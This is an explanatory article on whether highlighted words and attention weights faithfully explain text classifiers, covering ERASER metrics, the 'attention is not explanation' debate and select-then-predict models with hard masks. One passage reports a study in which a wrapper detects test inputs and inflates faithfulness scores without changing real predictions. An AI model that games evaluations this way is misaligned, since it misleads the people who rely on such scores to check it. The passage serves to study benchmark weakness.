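# Text classifiers whose highlighted words are faithful explanations by construction

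## Highlights, attention and two ways to seek faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or true or false for a proposed answer to a question about a passage. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and a person can learn very little from those numbers about why a text got its label. One common remedy is to show a few words of the text next to the label. Researchers call these words a *highlight* or a *rationale*. In one family of classifiers, the part of the model that decides on the label can read only the highlighted words, so at least some claims about which words mattered follow from how the program computes its answer.

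*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a scoring method with a two-sentence film review: "I like this movie. The acting is great." The label is positive, and the classifier in the illustration gives that label a probability of 0.7. Most people would highlight "like" and "great". Whether those two words accurately explain how the classifier arrived at 0.7 depends on its internal computation.

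### From words to a weighted sum

The classifier first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token appears. An *encoder*, usually the largest part of the network, then recomputes each vector using the others around it. The result for the token at position $i$ is its *contextual vector*, $h_i$. The word "great" has the same starting vector in "the acting is great" and in "a great disappointment", but the two contextual vectors differ. This use of context makes encoders useful, but it also causes the trouble with explanations. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that the contextual vector at one position may carry information from any or all of the other positions.

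To produce a single label, the classifier has to reduce all these vectors to one. *Attention*, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, developed for translation, does this with a weighted sum. The model computes a score $e_i$ for each of the $n$ tokens, a function named softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$, and the weights multiply the contextual vectors:

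$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(e_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i h_i .$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. The last layer of the classifier takes only $c$ as input and outputs a probability for each label. Suppose the text has just three tokens, "acting", "is" and "great", with scores 0, 0 and 2. The exponentials are 1, 1 and about 7.39, so "great" gets a weight of about 0.79 and each of the others about 0.11.

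Colouring "great" dark and the other two words pale can mislead as an explanation, because the 0.79 multiplies a contextual vector, which may also hold a good deal of information about "acting". Experiments from 2019 onwards gave researchers solid reasons to distrust such pictures.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. "True reasoning process" is hard to define for a neural network. Jain and colleagues use a narrower definition, which built-in highlights are meant to meet: an explanation is faithful if it reflects the information the model used to reach its output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still separates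 plausibility from faithfulness and adds a third property, utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do.

A plausible highlight that is unfaithful is easy to produce. Imagine a developer who collects film reviews in which people have marked the telling words, trains a separate program to imitate those marks, and displays its output beside the predictions of an existing classifier. On the review above, the program marks "like" and "great". It would mark the same two words if the classifier had really based its answer on the length of the review. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same set-up for explanations written out as sentences, and note that nothing in it guarantees faithfulness. They also give a reason to care: a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than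 a judge who sees no explanation at all. (Strictly, they say this "may be the worst-case scenario"; the comparison with no explanation is a natural reading of it.)

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the reverse case. The model correctly predicts that a beer review is positive about the beer's appearance, but its highlight is a single full stop. The highlight is faithful in the narrow sense, because the part of the model that made the prediction saw only the full stop, but no reader would find it convincing. Liu and colleagues admit they cherry-picked the example, but they trace it to a general weakness in which the component that picks the words can turn a meaningless token into a signal for the label.

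Asking people to rate highlights therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly do better with this system than without it, because the more plausible highlights accompany the correct predictions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had relied on.

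### Checking after training

Since people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, researchers test it on the model. They usually start with a *full-text model*, an ordinary classifier that reads the whole input, and a method that assigns each token an importance score after training. The scores can come from attention weights or from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. They can also come from LIME, which runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to its outputs. Sun notes that these methods are attractive in practice because they apply to almost any model without retraining or modification.

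The test itself is simple: delete the highlighted words and see whether the prediction changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, turned this idea into two numbers. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ gives to class $j$, the class it predicts for the full text $x$. Let $r$ be the highlight and $x \setminus r$ the text with the highlight removed. Then

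$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j ,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

*Comprehensiveness* should be high, because removing all the evidence should lower the model's confidence. In the illustration by Hsia and colleagues, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 on the full text and 0.4 on the words outside the highlight, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. *Sufficiency* should be low, because a small number means that the highlight alone supports the prediction nearly as well as the full text does. If the highlight alone gave 0.65, sufficiency would be 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. Either number is negative when the model is more confident on the reduced text. Hsia and colleagues flip the sign of sufficiency to make higher better, which matters when comparing results between papers.

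Some methods rank tokens without choosing a set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results. On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT (a pretrained encoder used in many of these experiments), LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, while random rankings scored 0.058 and 0.330. The two measures therefore do distinguish LIME's rankings from random ones. Both are still commonly used. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) computes them with log-probabilities to examine highlights for language models, and *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) bases its notion of faithfulness on them.

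A good score on a deletion test applies only to the inputs tested. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a related test, which checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations. They point out that one counterexample is enough to disprove faithfulness, while proving it might require checking the entire input space. The same is true of deletion tests, which also have other problems.

One problem is that the reduced texts are unnatural. Nobody writes "like great" as a film review, and a model may respond arbitrarily to fragments unlike anything in its training data. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) gives this as a reason why both scores can be inaccurate, and proposes blurring tokens in proportion to their importance instead of removing them whole. Another problem is redundancy. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes tests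 that erase words and retrain the model, and notes that they cannot distinguish an unfaithful explanation from a dataset that contains the same evidence twice. Redundancy also affects plain deletion. If we remove "great" from the example, "like" may keep the probability high, which gives a highlight of "great" a poor comprehensiveness score even if the classifier used that word.

Hsia and colleagues showed that a developer can raise the scores at will. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an original text, a highlight on its own or a text with its highlight missing, and wrapped the detector around an existing classifier. For original texts, the wrapper returned the classifier's usual answer. It returned full confidence in the predicted class for highlights, and none for texts with the highlight missing. On film reviews with attention-based highlights, comprehensiveness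 rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while classification performance and the highlights on ordinary reviews did not change. Even random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. Even if no honest developer would do this, the result shows that a highlight can score highly and have nothing to do with the prediction, and somebody who sees only the score cannot tell when this has happened.

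Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also rank the same two highlights in opposite orders, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows. The paper attributes this to the ambiguity of a highlight on its own, which could mean that the prediction depends on these words or that these words are enough to support it. When a text contains redundant evidence, the highlighted words can easily be enough to support the prediction even if it doesn't depend on them.

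### Building it in

The alternative is to arrange the computation so that some of these questions do not arise. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the classifier into two networks. The *selector* reads the whole text and produces a *mask*, a list with a one for each token it selects and a zero for each token it leaves out. The *predictor* receives only the selected tokens and outputs the label. (Lei and colleagues use the names "generator" and "encoder", and the second invites confusion with encoders in general.) In outline:

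> whole text → selector → mask → highlighted words only → predictor → label

In their opening example, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look, and the highlight is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The two networks learn together from the ratings alone, under a penalty for long or scattered selections. For the appearance rating, 96.3 per cent of the selected words fell in sentences that human annotators had assigned to appearance, against 80.6 per cent for an attention-based model. This is evidence that the highlights are plausible. The argument that they are faithful is based on the architecture, because the predictor cannot use a word that never reaches it, provided that the mask acts early enough in the computation.

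Dai and Goebel (2026) still use this design in *Learn from A Rationalist*, building the two-part model from BERT networks and replacing every unselected token's vector with zeros before the input reaches the predictor. Faithful highlights are also useful when the model is wrong. In one of their examples, a small model misjudges a film review because of a negative remark about a television adaptation of the film, and the highlight lets a reader see where the error came from.

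DeYoung and colleagues did not apply their own faithfulness scores to models designed to be faithful by construction. They regard such models as inherently faithful, assuming the two parts are independent, because the construction reveals which snippets the predictor used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue instead that a claim of being "inherently interpretable" should be tested with the same methods as explanations computed afterwards, and they observe that attention was once considered inherently interpretable too.

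Most of the disagreement disappears once the claim is narrow enough. The program is built so that the label comes only from the highlighted words, and no deletion test could make that more certain. This design does not support the much larger claim that the highlight reveals the model's *reasoning*. Jain and colleagues, who build a two-part model of their own, acknowledge this. Their guarantee covers which part of the document informed the label, but it doesn't explain why the selector chose that part or how the predictor used it.

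### The datasets

Experiments on built-in highlights keep returning to the same few collections of text.

- BeerAdvocate holds about 1.5 million beer reviews, averaging 145 words, with star ratings for appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression; for roughly a thousand of them, annotators recorded which aspect each sentence discusses.
- HotelReview consists of hotel reviews, which Liu and colleagues use for positive or negative judgements on a single aspect such as service.
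- Movies contains 2,000 film reviews, positive or negative, averaging over 700 tokens, with the telling phrases marked by hand.
- MultiRC pairs passages of about 300 tokens with questions and candidate answers, and the model has to decide whether an answer is true or false, often by combining several sentences.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, supplies single sentences of about 17 tokens with a positive or negative label.
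- AGNews has short news items, about 30 tokens each, for sorting into science, sports, business and world news.
- Evidence Inference draws on reports of randomised medical trials, and the label records whether a treatment significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not significantly change an outcome relative to a comparator; the full articles average nearly 4,800 tokens, so Jain and colleagues work with the abstracts.

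## Why an attention weight does not show which words were used

A heat map colours each word by its attention weight, but the weight applies to a contextual vector that may also hold information about other words. This colouring can mislead badly even in a text of two words.

### "Not good"

Take the text "not good" and shrink each vector to a single number, so that a negative total means a negative label. The word "not" starts at −3 and "good" at +1. Suppose the encoder computes each contextual vector by adding up both inputs, so both positions hold −2. If "not" gets an attention weight of 0.1 and "good" gets 0.9, the weighted sum is

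$$c = 0.1 \times (-2) + 0.9 \times (-2) = -2 ,$$

and the classifier correctly labels the text negative. The heat map, however, has a dark "good" beside a pale "not". Now remove "not" from the text. Only "good" remains, its contextual vector is +1, it gets all the attention, and the label becomes positive. The word with a tenth of the weight decided the sign.

The weights in this example have no effect. If "not" has a share $a$, the sum is $-2a - 2(1-a) = -2$ for every value of $a$. This case is extreme, since a real encoder will rarely give two positions identical vectors. But even if the vectors differed, the 0.9 would multiply a number to which the encoder has already added the −3 of "not". Even a weight of exactly zero on "not", which some attention functions can produce, would therefore not remove the word's influence.

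Without the mixing, the same weights would show how much the classifier used each word. The sum would be $-3a + (1-a) = 1 - 4a$, which is negative only when "not" has more than a quarter of the weight. At $a = 0.1$ the sum would be +0.6, so the classifier would get the label wrong, and the heat map would show that "not" had too little weight.

### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights in trained models can serve as explanations. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the text word by word in both directions and updates a running summary at each word. They added one attention layer on top and trained the model on seven binary classification datasets and several datasets for question answering and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

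They first ranked the tokens of each text by attention and compared this ranking with one based on gradients, with the attention weights fixed, and one based on how much the output changed when each word was deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients ran from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, and the deletion ranking gave similar values. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own, the averages rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

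This contrast is the best evidence in the paper that mixing causes the problem, and Jain and Wallace also suspect that the cause is computing attention over vectors that every word may have influenced. They acknowledge that gradients are not a gold standard, and that τ counts disagreements among unimportant words, which could artificially lower the score. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, and those two generally agreed with each other much better than either did with the LSTM's attention.

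A later comparison also suggests that attention-based rankings of words are worse when the encoder mixes information between words. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) ranked words by attention weight multiplied by its gradient, then deleted them in order of importance until the prediction changed. A better ranking requires fewer deletions. The average share of words deleted was 17 per cent for an encoder that processes each word separately, 27 per cent for a convolutional encoder, which mixes only nearby words, 44 per cent for the LSTM and 52 per cent for BERT. These encoders also differ in other ways, so the results don't establish that mixing causes the difference.

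Jain and Wallace also tested whether the prediction would change if the weights were different. They kept the contextual vectors fixed, shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one damning film review, the model put much of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed it by a median of 0.006. Every dataset contained texts whose output barely changed under different weights, including some where a single word had a very large weight. The clearest exception to this pattern was a set of hospital discharge summaries, where a few words strongly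 indicate diabetes and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

### Which objections stand

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing and responded only to the argument about interchangeable weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that some of the datasets were poor tests of attention. When they trained models with equal weights on all positions, the F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AGNews and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. On the diabetes summaries it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The objection is valid, because shuffling the weights shows little about attention in general if the task hardly needs attention. But it does not make a news classifier's heat map more reliable, since Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conclude that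 attention is not an explanation where the model does not need it.

Another objection was that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the network that computes them and chose new ones by hand for each text. An average IMDb film review has 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output number to preserve. It would be surprising if nobody could find an alternative. To make the test harder, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to match the first one's outputs while keeping its attention as different as possible:

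$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b) .$$

Here $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. Such models exist. On IMDb, one of them scored an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. As the difference in attention grew, the match between outputs usually worsened more than it had with the hand-picked weights, so the earlier result exaggerated how freely attention can change.

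The second model is not clearly the better test. A different network with different attention may compute its answer differently, so each heat map could be faithful to its own network. Swapping the attention weights inside one trained network tests only whether a particular output depends on those weights, but that is what matters for faithfulness. In the "not good" example, the swap gives the right answer.

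Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that trained attention is far from arbitrary. They took the weights from the LSTM and imposed them on a simple network that processes each word without context. On IMDb this network scored 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from the adversarial model. So the LSTM's weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. But this test measures how useful the words are to another model, and the LSTM may still have drawn on other words through its contextual vectors.

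Wiegreffe and Pinter's most quoted point is that attention may be *an* explanation without being *the* explanation. This seems right for plausible explanations, since several highlights can convince a reader equally well. The point is weaker for faithful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it makes sense to require a unique explanation if it is supposed to show how inputs lead to outputs. They conclude that their own adversarial models should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. A year later, they published *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* with Jain and Wallace, which presents the two-part model described earlier.

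### Training attention to pass the tests

Other researchers tried to make attention more faithful while keeping its ordinary positive weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) discusses two of these attempts and puts the word "improve" in quotation marks. The quotation marks are fair, because the methods raise scores on faithfulness tests but still let every word affect the prediction.

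**Pushing the vectors apart.** Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, start from the observation that LSTM vectors within one text point in similar directions. If they do, any weighted sum of them comes out much the same. Their measure is *conicity*, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all $n$ vectors:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\!\Big(h_i,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j\Big) .$$

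In "not good" the two vectors are identical and conicity is 1, the highest possible value. Ordinary LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77, while vectors pointing in random directions mostly scored below 0.3. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore added conicity to the training loss as a penalty, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct label:

$$L = -\,p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\text{conicity}(H) .$$

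On IMDb, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy fell from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the outputs considerably. The correlation between attention and gradients rose by about 65 per cent on average across the datasets, though it fell on one. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews dropped from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent.

Two vectors can be different and still contain information from the same words. Suppose the encoder in the example puts its sum in a separate slot for each word, giving (−2, 0) at "not" and (0, −2) at "good", and the output layer uses only the second slot. The vectors are then at right angles. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9 the output is −1.8, and with the weights swapped it is −0.2, so the shuffling test gives a better result than before. But "not" still determines the sign of the output with only a tenth of the weight, because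 deleting it changes the vector at "good" to (0, +1) and the output to +1.

One of the tests in this work can't detect the problem. Mohankumar and colleagues removed contextual vectors in order of attention and counted how many they had to remove before the decision changed. In the original "not good" model, removing the vector at "not" leaves the −2 at "good", so the decision stays negative, even though removing the word "not" itself reverses it.

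**Pulling each vector towards its own word.** Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, blame the training task. Nothing in classification rewards a model for keeping information about the word at each position, so the contextual vector can drift far from the word that labels it in the heat map. One of their remedies, which they call tying, penalises the distance between the contextual vector $h_t$ and the word's starting vector $e_t$, averaged over the $T$ tokens:

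$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_2^2 .$$

The other is a word-level objective borrowed from BERT. During training, the model predicts a hidden 15 per cent of the words from the rest, alongside the classification task.

They also rewrite the prediction in a way that explains the failed shuffling tests. The last layer is linear, with weights $W$ and a constant $b$, so its output is a weighted average of the outputs each position would produce alone:

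$$W\sum_{i}\alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_{i}\alpha_i\,(W h_i + b) .$$

In the two-word example, either position alone would produce −2. Tutek and Šnajder plotted these values for real sentences and found the same pattern in ordinary LSTMs, where most words, including neutral ones, already gave nearly the final prediction. Tying moved the predictions for neutral words back towards undecided. On SST, shuffling the weights then lowered F1 by 18.0 points instead of 5.0, while the score without shuffling fell only from 84.2 to 83.5. With the masked-word objective, shuffling lowered F1 by 15.6 points, but with a different attention formula the drop was 5.4, no better than the untreated model's 6.5.

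The penalty discourages mixing but does not prevent it. Suppose each position in the example now holds its own input plus half of the other, so "not" is at −2.5 and "good" at −0.5. The average squared distance from the inputs falls from 5 to 1.25. The output is −0.7 with the usual weights and −2.3 with the weights swapped, so the weights do affect the output. But "not" contributes −1.65 to the output of −0.7, and −1.35 of that contribution comes through the vector labelled "good". The masked-word objective requires some mixing, because a model can only predict a hidden word from its neighbours.

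Tutek and Šnajder say that their method is not foolproof. In their preliminary test of deeper networks on SST, shuffling lowered the ordinary model's score by 5.0 points with one LSTM layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. If that pattern holds for other architectures, attention on top of a deep modern encoder would be an even poorer guide to which words were used than attention in these small models.

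**Giving each word a score of its own.** Chrysostomou and Aletras leave the encoder alone and change the weighted sum:

$$c = \sum_{i} h_i\,\alpha_i\,s_{x_i} .$$

The extra factor $s_{x_i}$ depends only on which word is at position $i$, so "great" has the same score in every sentence. In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's starting vector by that number, and adds up the entries to get the score. The idea comes from old bag-of-words classifiers, which are easy to read because they give each word a fixed weight.

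They tested this by deleting words, a fairer test than removing contextual vectors. When they ranked words by attention times gradient, the share they had to delete before the prediction changed fell from 32 to 17 per cent with one attention formula and from 41 to 21 per cent with another. Classification scores hardly changed. When they ranked words by attention weight alone, as heat maps normally do, the share fell much less, from 44 to 39 per cent and from 60 to 52 per cent. The weights alone did worse than before when they deleted only the top-ranked word. The proportion of predictions that changed fell from 8.4 to 7.3 per cent with the first formula and from 5.4 to 4.3 per cent with the second.

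The formula suggests a reason. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ has $s_{x_i}$ as a factor, so a ranking that uses the gradient includes the new score, while a ranking by $\alpha_i$ alone leaves it out. The gain may therefore come less from better attention weights than from adding a second, context-free list of word weights. A score of zero also does not exclude a word. If "not" has a score of 0 and "good" has a score of 1 in the original example, the output is $0.9 \times (-2) = -1.8$, which still includes the −3 from "not".

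### What a unique set of weights would prove

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) use linear algebra to address the problem of interchangeable weights. Write the $n$ attention weights as a row $\alpha$, and let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, each with $d$ entries, so that the weighted sum is $c = \alpha T$. Suppose a row of numbers $z$, not all zero, adds up to zero and satisfies $zT = 0$. Then $\alpha$ and $\alpha + z$ produce the same $c$. Such a $z$ always exists when the text has more than $d + 1$ tokens, which means at least 66 tokens for vectors of 64 entries. Softmax weights are all positive, so scaling $z$ down far enough keeps the new weights positive too, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same $c$.

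Their solution is to delete the part of $\alpha$ that has no effect. They add a column of ones to $T$, which keeps track of the sum of the weights, and project $\alpha$ onto the space spanned by the columns:

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \text{proj}_{\,\text{Im}([T,\,1])}(\alpha) .$$

Naim and Asher call the result *efficient attention*. It gives the same $c$ as the original weights, and any two sets of weights that add up to one and produce the same $c$ from the same $T$ have the same projection. In experiments on four of the datasets from the 2019 debate, replacing the weights with their projections changed the predictions by a root mean square of 0.02 to 0.03, which they attribute to approximation errors in the calculation.

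This part of the argument is sound, but Naim and Asher are wrong to claim that the projected weights are always a probability distribution, with no negative weights. They emphasize this claim because negative weights are hard to interpret. For example, suppose three tokens have the one-number vectors 1, 0 and −1 and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The projection is about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15), which adds up to one and gives the same $c$ of 0.97, but the third weight is negative. Their proof works for two tokens. For longer texts, it removes one weight and treats the rest as a smaller case of the same problem, although the rest may no longer add up to one.

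They also describe the weights as identifiable from the model's *predictions*, but the algebra shows only that the weights can be identified from $c$ if $T$ is known. A two-way classifier then turns $c$ into a single number, and many different vectors give the same number. To show that different efficient weights lead to different predictions, Naim and Asher replaced each weight $\alpha_i$ with $1 - \alpha_i$ and found that the predictions changed. But the new weights add up to $n - 1$ instead of one, so they aren't an attention distribution, and the change in their total could by itself have changed the predictions.

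Even with these gaps repaired, the method could not show which words the model used. In "not good", both rows of $T$ are −2, and the projection of (0.1, 0.9) is (0.5, 0.5). Every other split has the same projection, which correctly and helpfully shows that the split didn't matter. But the projection doesn't show what either word did, because any two-word text in which both positions have the same nonzero vector gets (0.5, 0.5), whether one word reversed the label or both pointed the same way. The projection takes $T$ as given, and the encoder has already put the −3 into both of its rows. Keeping the −3 out of the vector for "good" requires removing "not" before the encoder runs.

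## What hard selection guarantees and where the mask must act

A two-part model can remove "not" in this way if every value in its mask is exactly one or zero. This is called *hard selection*, and its guarantee has a short proof. But the guarantee is narrower than it first appears, and a small change in where the program applies the mask can break it.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the starting vectors of the tokens, $m(x)$ the selector's mask and $p$ the predictor. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each token's vector by its mask value. The whole model is then

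$$f(x) = p\big(m(x) \odot x\big), \qquad m(x) \in \{0,1\}^n .$$

The *exclusion guarantee* concerns two texts $x$ and $x'$:

$$\text{if } m(x) = m(x') = m \ \text{ and } \ x_i = x'_i \text{ wherever } m_i = 1, \ \text{ then } f(x) = f(x').$$

To prove this, we can compare the two masked texts position by position. Where $m_i = 1$, they contain $x_i$ and $x'_i$, which are equal by assumption. Where $m_i = 0$, both contain zero. So $m \odot x = m \odot x'$, and $p$ gives the same output for both.

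The proof holds for predictors of any size and with any weights, including random ones. It assumes that the predictor is deterministic and receives only the masked text as input. Some selectors draw the mask at random, and the guarantee then holds separately for each mask drawn.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this property "certification of exclusion" and define it to mean that "any unselected input is guaranteed to have no contribution to prediction". Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, repeat the definition almost word for word. The definition is too strong for the whole model, because the selector reads every word. Changing an unselected word can change the mask, which can change the label.

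For example, suppose a selector keeps only the word with the largest absolute value. In "not good", with "not" at −3 and "good" at +1, it keeps "not" and the predictor outputs −3. If "fine" (+2) replaces "good", the mask stays the same, so the output does too, as the guarantee requires. But if "superb" (+5) replaces "good", the selector keeps "superb" and the label becomes positive, so the label depended on the second word even though it was outside the original highlight.

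Real selectors can be just as easy to manipulate. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted irrelevant sentences with the opposite sentiment into reviews, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review. On beer reviews, the accuracy of a two-part model called SPECTRA fell only from 95.4 to 89.7 per cent, while a full-text model fell from 93.8 to 59.5. On hotel reviews, SPECTRA did worse than the full-text model, falling from 94.5 to 51.3 per cent, barely better than guessing, while the full-text model fell from 99.5 to 79.3. The likely reason is that the selectors highlighted the inserted words. When Chen and colleagues added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to hotel reviews, the selector of another two-part model highlighted the adjective 98.5 per cent of the time. These failures don't contradict the guarantee, because the inserted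 text changed the mask.

A highlight therefore also does not prove that the highlighted words determine the label. *Abductive explanations*, described in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), do provide such a proof. The method starts with all the features of an input, drops them one at a time, and uses logic to check whether any change to the dropped features could alter the predicted class. If so, the feature just dropped goes back in. The features that remain guarantee the class for every input that shares them. The highlight "not" fails this test, because "not superb" also contains "not" and gets a positive label. However, the exclusion guarantee fixes the predictor's entire output, including its confidence, whereas two inputs that share an abductive explanation may get very different confidence levels.

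The guarantee also covers only the unselected words, which the predictor never receives. The predictor may still ignore some of the selected words. A selector that keeps the entire text therefore satisfies the guarantee without showing which words the predictor used.

### Four places to apply the mask

The proof requires the mask to act before the predictor mixes information between tokens. The example from the previous section shows why. The encoder adds up both inputs, and the selector keeps only "good":

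| Where the mask acts | Output for "not good" | Does the guarantee hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting "not" from the text | +1 | Yes |
| Setting the starting vector of "not" to zero | +1 | Yes |
| Blocking attention to "not" in every layer and pooling only "good" | +1 | Yes |
| Leaving "not" out of the final pooling step only | −2 | No |

**Deleting the unselected text** is the simplest option to reason about. In FRESH, the two-part model that Jain and colleagues built, the predictor is a separate network that receives only extracted snippets, in both training and use. Deletion leaves no gaps between the selected tokens, so it gives a stronger guarantee than the formula does. Any two texts whose selected tokens form the same sequence get the same output, even if the texts differ in length and in where those tokens appeared.

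Closing the gaps between selected words can create phrases that are not in the original text. If the selector picks "not" and "good" from "the plot is not dull and the acting is good", the predictor receives "not good". A reader who sees the two words highlighted in their original places may not realise this. Jain and colleagues tested both scattered highlights and single unbroken spans, which avoid the problem.

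**Replacing tokens or zeroing their vectors.** Here the text keeps its length, and each unselected token becomes a fixed placeholder. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) uses the vector of BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word during pretraining:

$$\hat{\alpha}_i\, e_i + (1 - \hat{\alpha}_i)\, e_{\text{mask}} .$$

A token keeps its vector $e_i$ when its mask value $\hat{\alpha}_i$ is one and is replaced by the placeholder $e_{\text{mask}}$ when it is zero. The proof works as before with $e_{\text{mask}}$ in place of the zero vector. The placeholder may well affect the prediction, since the encoder processes it like any other token, but its effect cannot depend on which word it replaced.

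Placeholders can still cause practical problems. Jain and colleagues warn that zeroed vectors may harm training in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, especially when the lower layers stay fixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) computed Contextual Impact scores twice, once by removing tokens and once by masking them. The two versions correlated strongly for BERT (Kendall's τ = 0.87) but not significantly for Pythia, a language model pretrained without a mask token. The sample was small, but the result suggests that removing words and masking them can lead to different predictions in some models, even though both exclude the words equally strictly.

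**Blocking attention in every layer.** Transformers mix information through attention. In each layer, a token's new vector includes a weighted sum over the tokens of the layer below. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, add a term to the attention scores of a picture classifier, whose tokens are small patches of the image:

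$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}} + M\right)V .$$

The matrices $Q$ and $K$ produce the scores, $V$ holds the vectors to add up, and $D$ is their length. The mask $M$ is added to the scores and has one entry for each pair of tokens, which is 0 when the selector keeps both tokens and −∞ when it drops either of them. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, a selected token gives every unselected token a weight of exactly zero. At the bottom of the network, a selected token's vector depends only on that token. Each layer computes the selected tokens' new vectors only from the selected tokens' vectors in the layer below, so they depend only on selected tokens all the way to the top. *LEAP* (2026), a method for speeding up a type of language model, uses this property to append extra tokens without affecting the original ones.

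The argument fails if even one layer is unblocked. If the first layer is unblocked, "good" picks up the −3 from "not" there, and blocking attention in later layers cannot remove it.

The formula is also undefined for unselected tokens, because every score in such a token's row is −∞ and softmax divides zero by zero. Programmers often avoid this by replacing −∞ with a large negative number such as −10,000. But adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the unselected token attends to the whole text as if there were no mask. This is harmless as long as no later computation uses that token's vector.

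If the mask acts only at the pooling step, the encoder processes the full text, and the program then discards the contextual vectors of unselected tokens. In the example, the vector for "good" is already −2 before masking, so the output is −2. Replacing "not" with "very", worth +1, changes the output to +2. The guarantee fails because the outputs differ even though the mask and the selected word are the same in both texts.

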